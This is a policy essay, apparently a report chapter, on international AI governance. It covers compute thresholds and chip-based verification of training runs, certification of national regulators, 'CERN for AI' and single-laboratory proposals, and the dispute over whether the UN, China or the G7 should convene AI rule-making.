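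A treaty can deal with some of this by counting all the computing operations used to develop a model, wherever they took place. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips, including use after training. They define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips over several months. They concede that smaller deployments of a frontier model might also be dangerous and that most of their methods would miss these deployments.

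Better algorithms are a harder problem. A treaty could lower its limit every year, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection. The European Union puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some researchers, however, already want to raise that figure to 10²⁶, according to Ansari, because the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months.

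*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the most detailed technical proposal of that year, gives the best argument for inspecting the largest training runs. New abilities are likely to appear there first, so inspectors would catch the models for which society has had the least time to prepare. This is a good reason for a compute limit, but it is weaker than the case for counting plutonium. A compute limit only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, until developers can produce it with less compute than the limit allows.

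An even sharper difference is that models can be copied. The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium would show up as a shortfall in the owner's accounts, but copying a model leaves nothing missing, and the thief can run the copy on ordinary consumer chips. Shavit accepts this and aims to control only the creation of models. An agency would therefore also have to set security standards for finished models, as OpenAI's founders proposed.

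An inspector can establish that a company exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but even an exact count would not show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear inspections, which use physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, with AI, where there is no comparable way to detect harm in advance.

### Counting chips and checking their work

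Civilian use of a technology does not rule out inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the IAEA manages to police them. AI is harder in one respect, because two training runs may use identical hardware and differ only in code and data. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been computing without learning the developer's secrets. Shavit proposed to do it in four steps:

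1. **Register the chips.** In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the kind suited to efficient training. Monitors would count the chips as they left the factories. Each would have a permanent identity number, and an international directory would record its owner and any resale or loss. (Chinese and Western scientists who met that October wanted governments to register powerful models too.)
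2. **Record what they do.** At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of part of the model then in its memory. It would also store a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the copy that reveals nothing about its contents. The owner could not swap in an innocent model beforehand without knowing when the next copy was due.
3. **Inspect a sample.** Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their identity numbers, read the fingerprints and look for tampering. An owner who did not want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site.
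4. **Re-run parts of the training.** The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would start from one version, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether they arrived close to the next. A match would show that the transcript was genuine, and they could then compare it with the rules.

The re-run would take place on a small group of computers that both sides trusted and that had no connection to the outside world. The developer would at first hand over only fingerprints of the data, then load the data itself inside this sealed system. Inspectors would learn whether the run complied but would not see the data or take away the model.

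Sampling keeps the work manageable. Imagine that a company reaches the limit of 10²⁶ operations and secretly keeps its 29,000 chips training for another 100 days, in a world with 10 million AI chips. The run occupies 0.29% of them. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those in the run will hold incriminating evidence from any given month. A chip drawn at random then has a probability *q* of about 0.28% of exposing the company. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to draw

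*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*).

For a 90% chance, *n* is about 830 chips over the 100 days, which a handful of people could check.

Smaller training runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculated that to detect a run of about 10²⁵ operations on chips three times as fast as the H100, inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year worldwide. If each inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, the agency would need 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. To detect a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they would have to examine about 2.4 million chips a year. These numbers also grow with the world's stock of chips. An agency with a modest staff could therefore monitor the largest training runs, but not everyone who trains a model.

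Shavit acknowledged gaps in this design. The same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell these from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Other researchers had fooled early versions of the re-running test, and a government could use more computing power to forge a transcript than the original training required. Inspectors would have one advantage, because the developer would have to submit its transcript without knowing which tests they would use. The IAEA keeps some of its methods secret for the same reason.

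### What works now and what is unbuilt

No government checks compute independently. Ansari reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all relied on developers' own figures. He also rated 20 hardware methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The human methods could start soonest because they need little preparation. Engineers on a secret training run may talk, and an interviewer may notice that their stories do not match. However, nobody knows how well this would work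 in a country where a whistleblower risks prison.

Physical security is also well understood. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues that inspectors could jointly monitor data centre entrances within two years, mostly using existing fences and cameras. American and Soviet monitors did much the same outside each other's missile factories. Cameras can show that nobody has added or removed chips, but not what the chips are doing.

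| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | In use, according to Ansari | Leave out privately owned data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon, according to Baker and colleagues | Depend on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart | Shows where chips are but not their work |
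| Electricity use of a whole site | Good enough to find large sites | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Sensors on individual chips | Laboratory tests | Inspectors need a trustworthy recording of permitted work |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Designs | Both sides must trust the device |
| Counters built into chips | No working prototype | Years to develop and spread |

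Counters built into chips would give the most direct evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had begun in 2026, the counters would be widespread by about 2032 to 2034. By then chip factories may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to set up the registry that everything else depends on.

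Equipment added outside the chips could work with existing ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the traffic of a group of chips for later checks, but the device is only a schematic design so far.

Research on sensors is more advanced. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the electric current. He trained a detection program only on permitted work, so the method did not require advance knowledge of how an operator might disguise prohibited training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches that contained prohibited training and detected all 188 episodes hidden within permitted work. It failed when the operator had secretly run training during the inspectors' reference recording,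 and it could do so without any sign of trouble.

This result is encouraging, but it falls far short of what a treaty would need. Kimpson tested one chip with a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting.

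The layers also have to cover every route to a breach. Baker and colleagues identify four things to verify: that reported models came from the reported training, that their test results are genuine, that all the chips in known data centres are accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. Even perfect checks at declared data centres would miss an undeclared one, the same problem that Iraq's secret buildings posed for nuclear inspectors.

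*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that deals with the missing verification technology by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors would then check that the chips stayed off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the owner, much as the IAEA can report a state whose compliance it cannot confirm. But it would also shut down chips that run commercial services, and few governments would accept that unless they thought the danger was extreme.

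### Letting inspectors in

Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also expose secrets. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the early 1970s because it feared espionage, so the first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied on satellites and other remote surveillance. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that companies have also resisted inspection. The American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The worry is stronger for AI, since a thief who gets into the right computer can take the entire product.

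The best reply comes from Baker, who notes that states have accepted inspectors close to things they guard just as carefully. Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. IAEA inspectors work near sensitive centrifuges, and the agency reported in 1998 that there had been no substantiated leak of the information it collected. Shavit's sealed computers would similarly let inspectors check a training run without seeing its confidential details, if engineers can build computers that both sides trust.

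The cost of inspections should not be an obstacle. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than the price of a single large data centre. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs. The estimate excludes the cost of developing new hardware and any slowing of the chips.

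Governments took a long time to accept nuclear inspections. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and short-notice inspections would once have seemed an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept routine inspections of each other's missiles until 1987. Baker concludes that governments should start with a limited system for overseeing AI and give it the authority to grow. This advice is sensible, but the IAEA closed its largest gap only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and governments may not have as long to learn with AI.

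These precedents also provide little evidence about China, which was not a party to the missile treaties and joined the NPT as one of its five nuclear-weapon states. The United States had needed to threaten trade restrictions to carry out even routine checks on exports to China.

### Punishing a breach

The IAEA cannot punish violators severely, and the NPT sets no penalties. The agency can suspend its own assistance, and it reports serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, but member states decide what happens next. Inspectors discovered that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but years of diplomacy failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

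The treaty also began as a bargain among unequal states. The five recognised nuclear powers, which also hold vetoes in the Security Council, kept their weapons and shared an interest in preventing other states from acquiring them. An AI agency would instead mainly have to inspect two of those powers, the United States and China, because they have the most advanced AI industries. Either could veto a penalty against itself. An "IAEA for AI" that inspected every country except these two would miss most frontier AI development.

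For China and the United States, the US–Soviet missile treaties are a closer precedent than the IAEA. American and Soviet officials inspected each other directly, and each side could respond to cheating by abandoning its own limits. The United States did so when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. The threat of withdrawal deters cheating only while both sides prefer mutual limits to a race. Verification cannot create that preference, but it can give a government that already prefers limits enough confidence to accept them.

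The states that control the supply of chips could refuse to sell to countries that rejected inspections and reward those that accepted them. The NPT contains a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Shavit suggested that the United States might also relax its export controls on China if the two governments agreed on permitted uses of restricted chips and could verify compliance. Washington would first have to treat those controls as negotiable, but it tightened them in October 2023.

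## Two other designs: certifying countries' rules, and one shared laboratory

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that each country's own regulator inspect its data centres, and that an international organisation check the regulators instead of sending in its own staff as an inspectorate would. Others proposed a shared laboratory, usually called "CERN for AI", where countries would study or build advanced systems together.

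### How certification would work

Trager and colleagues called their organisation the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would cover all AI except what states build themselves for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They put civilian AI first because private companies led the field and because they expected military arms control to take longer. The plan has six steps:

1. Countries with leading AI companies set up regulators that license developers, make them liable for harm, and help other countries do the same.
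2. Governments agree, through the IAIO, on minimum standards for these regulators.
3. The IAIO audits each country to see whether the standards are in national law and whether the regulator can enforce them. It certifies countries, never companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified country.
5. They may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
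6. To earn a certificate, a country may have to write these trade restrictions into its own law.

Making enforcement a condition of certification is clever because the penalty would apply by default, and a government would have to change its own law to spare an offender. International penalties are often weak because some government has to choose to impose them, and each would rather leave that to another. Trager and colleagues admitted that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that it could unravel if one or two key markets left. They also cited a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

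The standards could require three kinds of licence: for frontier models above a set amount of training compute, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 advanced chips as example thresholds. At the speed an H100 reaches in real training, 1,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A data centre just too small to need a licence could therefore train a model that required one, and the regulator would have to learn of it from the developer.

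Leaving inspections to national regulators also protects secrets. If an American inspector learned how OpenAI trains its models, that knowledge would at least stay in the United States. The protection is incomplete, because the IAIO would need some of that knowledge to write good standards. If a company found a more efficient training method, the compute threshold should fall, but explaining why would reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggested that a government could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, though they expected other countries to find this less persuasive.

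### The precedents in aviation and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The European Union and China have related policies, and China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to satisfy ICAO's auditors.

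Countries under this pressure also get help. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and three other countries donated courses. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement.

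The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, works similarly. It judges countries against 40 recommendations and checks whether their rules achieve 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them. Ho and colleagues observe that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest. The share of countries that comply rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

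Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell as well. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identified two common ways that certification fails. Either the holder does not do what the certificate implies, or the holder does and the programme still misses its goal. An AI standard could miss its goal even if every country obeyed it, because nobody yet knows which tests reliably make a frontier model safe.

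### A country that fails its audit

For example, a middle-sized country with several large data centres might copy the IAIO's standards into law but leave enforcement to a regulator that has four employees and has never checked what a developer told it. The auditors would approve the law but not the enforcement, and the country would lose its certificate after a one-year grace period.

A local company that sells medical software built on its own model can no longer export to certified countries. Neither can a furniture maker whose designers use the same model, even though the furniture itself is harmless. Foreign suppliers stop shipping chips to the data centres. All three industries now want the government to hire more inspectors, and they probably have more influence over it than the IAIO does. The government could also ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, an option that Trager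 and colleagues intended for countries without the staff to do it themselves, though national courts would still impose any penalties.

The pressure works in this case because the country needs its customers more than they need it. It also depends on customs officers knowing which model the furniture designers used, which they cannot tell by inspecting a chair.

### Trade law, the internet and China

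Trade law looks like the smallest obstacle. World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided they are not disguised protectionism. A tribunal might apply a "necessity test", which weighs the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade the measure restricts, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues thought that effective controls based on international standards would probably pass. That seems right for the medical software, but the ban on chairs would be harder to defend, since a government could restrict the model itself instead of the chairs.

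Online services are a bigger problem because a model on a foreign server can answer users anywhere, whereas an aircraft has to land somewhere. A government can fine a local company that uses an uncertified service, but it has much less power over a private user and almost none over a criminal who wants help with a cyber attack. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that export controls would have to change to deal with software. Certification would thus work best against companies that sell their products openly, but the worst misuse may come from others.

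Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, weaken both trade penalties. Once a model is public, a ban on exporting it is useless. A company could also download a model from an uncertified country, train it a little further and sell it as its own. The timber industry tracks certified wood through every sale to deal with a similar problem, and developers can mark digital files to show where they came from. These marks help honest sellers prove a product's origin, but sellers who want to hide it have a strong incentive to remove them.

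China is the hardest case because it is a huge market and supplies goods to almost everyone. If China stayed out, members would have to refuse any Chinese product made with the help of Chinese AI. As factories adopt the technology, that could grow to a large part of world trade, and few governments would give up that much.

Bringing China in would be difficult too. Trager and colleagues treated certification as necessary but probably not sufficient for buying advanced chips, so Washington could keep its chip export controls on China even after China had submitted to audits and been certified. Those controls are the penalty that was supposed to persuade China to join, and because the United States has already imposed them, it would have to offer to lift them.

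Trager and colleagues recognised that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They suggested reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the leading AI countries, as the IAEA does for the ten most advanced in nuclear technology. China would then help write the standards, which would have some value. A smaller club could also start without China. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack thought that a few major players might be enough at first, since their trade policies would draw in others. But Ho and colleagues warned that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to recruit other countries later. I expect Brazil or Kenya would join such a club for its markets, and China would build a rival one.

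### Certification since 2023

No organisation certifies countries' AI rules. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for governments to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). Neither the United States nor China joined them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

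The plan also assumes that the leading countries have regulators to audit. In July 2026 the United States was still deciding what kind of regulator to have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

There has been more activity on certifying products and companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends certification as a way for countries with different laws to trust each other's AI systems. Countries already recognise each other's accredited testers and certifiers through international networks, but these networks do not yet cover AI properly. Such certificates could save companies from repeating tests in every market, but they would not show whether a government supervises its developers.

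The closest thing to an audit of countries is the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, which assessed the readiness of 24 countries, including China, to govern frontier AI. It used 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the report's three leaders, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. Most of the countries had reasonably good institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents, or for governing data, supply chains and open-source models. Many would therefore resemble the imaginary country with a good law and four inspectors. The report says it does not judge or rank any country, but an IAIO would have to judge countries in order to certify them.

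Any audit would also miss military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the laws it covers. Governments often do not publish the rules for those systems, so an outsider cannot tell whether any exist.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN began when twelve countries pooled their money after the Second World War to do research that none of them could afford alone. Its founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results. This makes cooperation much easier, because members need not worry that a colleague will take weapons research home, and there is little for spies to steal. It also helps that no company's profits depend on keeping research on particle collisions secret.

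Trager and colleagues describe CERN's research as possibly dual-use to a degree, meaning that it could have military as well as civilian uses. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, CERN's founders also wanted Europe to master nuclear physics and become less dependent on the United States and the Soviet Union. CERN could still separate its science from its members' weapons programmes, but a laboratory for frontier AI could not, because the model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison.

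People have used the name for at least three institutions. The most modest is a joint research project on safety, which Ho and colleagues called the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and leading companies would agree to give it access to their models. Its researchers would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues argued that such work may attract too little money because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead the project, with a broad membership later.

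The project might take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they could do more good, so Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments. Access to models is harder to arrange, since a visiting researcher might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. They proposed matching access to the task. Researchers testing for dangerous abilities can often just send the model questions, while those studying its internal workings need the model itself but can usually work with an older one. This would allow a good deal of useful research, including with Chinese scientists, though companies would still decide what outsiders could see.

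Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would supply AI to poorer countries, much as Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for them. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. The Collaborative could also use its AI systems to repair weaknesses in power grids or detect misuse of other models. Ho and colleagues speculated that a neutral coalition with strong AI might make the United States and China less afraid of falling behind.

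Ho and colleagues had doubts about both purposes. A country without reliable electricity or trained programmers needs more than access to a model. A system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself, so distributing it widely would spread the risk along with the benefits. They considered excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. A strict version of that rule would exclude both the United States and China, whose armed forces want the technology.

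### A single laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one laboratory the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, and hoped the United States and China would champion the plan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which by one common definition means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An international treaty would require cloud companies to block training runs above a compute cap by anyone outside the laboratory. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal everywhere.

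The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more powerful; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for finding medicines, which it could share with all members at little cost.

The best argument for a monopoly is that a laboratory with no competitors could stop without falling behind. A company that pauses for two years to understand its model will lose customers to one that does not, and a government may fear that pausing would let a rival state get ahead. *Taking control* (2023) also makes this argument for MAGIC, and relies on a worldwide compute cap to keep the laboratory out of a race.

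The cap would have to be very strict. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations, which 290 H100 chips could perform in 100 days. That is a hundredth of the computing power used in the previous section's example, and a run that size would be far harder for inspectors to detect. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that cost $3 million in 2023 would cost about $100,000 in 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore proposed to keep lowering the cap.

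Secrecy would also be difficult. The laboratory would have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate groups under surveillance and could be imprisoned for leaks. A neutral country such as Singapore might host it. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but it is a poor example because Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb.

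These conditions might deter many of the best researchers, who would also have to accept limits on what they could do after leaving. A single laboratory could also make a mistake with no independent team to notice it. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would be a real improvement, but each extra site would increase the risk of theft.

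The most serious objection is that whoever controlled MAGIC would control the only advanced AI in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues answered that all members would share the benefits, and *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight". But for security reasons, Hausenloy and colleagues would let most countries join the ban while admitting only a few to the most advanced research. The others would have to trust those few with enormous power. The United States and China would each have to give up its own frontier development and believe that the other had done the same. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether the ban was politically feasible, but they suggested that the United States and a few other countries could first impose national bans and then turn them into a treaty.

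Hausenloy and colleagues took encouragement from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but in that case industry could switch to a substitute for the harmful chemicals. They admitted that there was little evidence yet for safer kinds of AI that could replace today's models, so their treaty would ask countries to give up a valuable technology before anyone had an alternative.

### Europe's version

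Since 2023 the idea has got furthest in Europe, though its purpose has changed there. In November 2025 the EU launched a virtual institute called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, it pools computing power, data, researchers and money from member states and companies, both to develop frontier AI and to use AI in science. An official quoted in Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* said the aim was "connecting the dots" between existing scientists.

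The pilot has a budget of €107 million (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has campaigned for the idea, estimated in *Building CERN for AI* that a real laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, about 300 times as much. In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase and looking for members of its academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). In February 2026 the European Commission announced a separate EU competition that will fund one project to train a European frontier model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026).

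China has no part in these plans except as a competitor. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* justifies a European laboratory largely by the need to catch up with the United States and China. Twelve countries founded CERN for a fairly similar reason, but such a laboratory is nearly the opposite of what Hausenloy and colleagues wanted, because it would add another competitor to the race. China has meanwhile promoted its own organisation for AI cooperation, which Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents as an answer to developing countries' needs. The organisation's aims are closer to those of the Frontier AI Collaborative than to those of a safety laboratory.

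### Comparing the designs

Ho and colleagues did not intend their four institutions as alternatives. A scientific commission could run safety research as well as review it. The Collaborative could give countries a reason to accept the Advanced AI Governance Organization's standards. Import bans like those in the IAIO plan could also penalize countries that stay out.

They also judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help with rivalry between states, and that jointly developing or distributing AI might. They thought assessing evidence, researching safety and setting standards would not help. Governments have so far made the most progress on these last three, probably because they require little from the United States and China.

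| Body | Power | Needs from the United States and China | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publishes findings but cannot compel anyone | Experts, and access to companies' unpublished data | Two at work. China supports both; the United States voted against the UN panel and did not back the 2026 Safety Report |
| Inspectorate | Checks chips and training runs against agreed limits | Entry to data centres, and acceptance of penalties | None exists, and engineers have yet to build some of the monitoring equipment |
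| Certification of countries | Approves or rejects national rules; members restrict trade with countries that fail | Working regulators, outside audits, and a deal on chips | None exists. Some governments want to explore a body that enforces standards, without either power |
| Shared laboratory | Ranges from research alone to a monopoly on advanced AI | Access to models for a safety project; an end to national frontier development for a monopoly | No global laboratory. The EU has a small virtual institute |

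## Who should convene the world: the United Nations, China's initiative or a coalition

Governments disagree about who has the right to set up these bodies. The dispute is about legitimacy, or whether those who must follow a rule accept that whoever made it was entitled to do so. The United Nations can claim legitimacy because nearly every country has a seat. A small group of countries with advanced AI industries can argue that rules achieve little unless the governments that oversee the leading companies agree to them. China has mostly relied on the first argument and the United States on the second, though neither has been consistent.

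### The Security Council, July 2023

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under Britain's presidency (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). At the meeting, Secretary-General Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). Those three organisations do very different jobs, so he left open how much power the new one would have.

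Guterres also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already widely available, private companies led the field, and people could move AI tools around the world almost without trace, unlike nuclear material. All three points count against modeling an AI agency on the IAEA. He promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI to private companies. He asked for ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, misuse and safety flaws. No standards for such tests existed, so companies knew far more than the governments dealing with them. Clark expected any approach to fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and had no means of measurement. This was sound advice, but it did not address the harder question of who would act on a bad test result.

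In what he called his personal view, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that people must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, because experts would reach consensus more easily on technical matters.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to them, and wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI in line with its own conditions. He complained that certain developed countries were forming "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct other countries' technology. He did not name the United States, but it had introduced chip export controls nine months earlier.

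The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, wanted much less from the UN. He welcomed further discussion in the Council but did not take up the idea of a new entity. His most concrete request was that other states endorse a declaration Washington had already drafted on the responsible military use of AI. He added that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", a remark that could apply to China, although he did not name it.

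Brazil's delegate objected to the venue. He argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every member state sits, was a better place for a long discussion than the 15-member Security Council. He had a point, but the Assembly lacks the Council's power to impose sanctions. The Council is the UN's most powerful body, but it represents few countries, and five of them hold vetoes.

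### China's initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to Guterres (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The English version (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven non-binding suggestions.

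Several of the suggestions concern safety. China calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, with different rules for different kinds of AI. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also says countries should work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and major powers should be prudent with military AI. Other suggestions cover privacy, discrimination, ethical review and the use of AI to prevent AI risks.

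Little of this would have been controversial in Washington, partly because it is so general. The text does not define the risk levels, set a threshold for training compute or name a tester. It also does not cover frontier models in particular, or what governments should do if human control fails.

The fourth suggestion is mostly about trade. China argues that every state, whatever its size or political system, should have the same right to build and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is how Beijing would describe the American chip controls. Washington had tightened those controls the day before Xi spoke. The timing was probably a coincidence, since such a text takes more than a day to prepare.

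An equal right to develop AI appeals to countries that fear being left behind, but it is in tension with the suggestions on safety. An effective inspectorate would sometimes have to stop a project, and the government concerned could call that obstruction. China could answer that a limit binding everyone is neither unilateral nor exclusive. That answer works for a treaty that both powers have signed, but it does not help with the existing chip controls. The United States also defends those on security grounds, and the initiative contains no test for distinguishing a safety restriction from a commercial one.

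Under the same proposal, countries would share AI on open-source terms. This would help poorer countries and Chinese companies that publish their models, but it would make a dangerous model harder to contain.

Critics who fear state control can point to the initiative's second suggestion. Under it, suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere with another country's "social order". A government could cite this against a foreign chatbot that answered questions about its leaders honestly. China's own rules already required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The criticism has some merit, but democracies also expect foreign products to obey their laws. It would become much more serious if an international body helped enforce national censorship, which the initiative does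 not propose.

The remaining suggestions would raise China's standing among developing countries and require little of China. It wants those countries to have more say and more help with AI. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern the technology, but supporting discussions commits it to very little. China asks for decisions by consensus and respect for differences in national policy, so one unwilling government could hold up a new rule.

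### The G7 and its critics

The Biden administration preferred to start with allies. Three days after the Security Council met, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies. It had consulted 20 other countries, including Britain, India and Kenya, but not China. It hoped the commitments would support the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) had begun that May.

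On 30 October 2023 the G7 published eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test their models, report what the models can and cannot do, and protect them from theft.

The main argument for a group like this is speed. Seven governments with broadly similar laws took about five months to agree on a text. Nearly all the leading developers outside China were based in those countries, so a code those companies followed would have covered most frontier models in 2023, even without support from other governments.

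But the rest of the world also uses those models. The UN's advisory body later examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none. Japan opened a "friends group" for the Hiroshima process in May 2024, and 49 countries and regions initially joined. They were endorsing rules that others had already written, so the group does not fully answer the criticism that the G7 is a rich countries' club.

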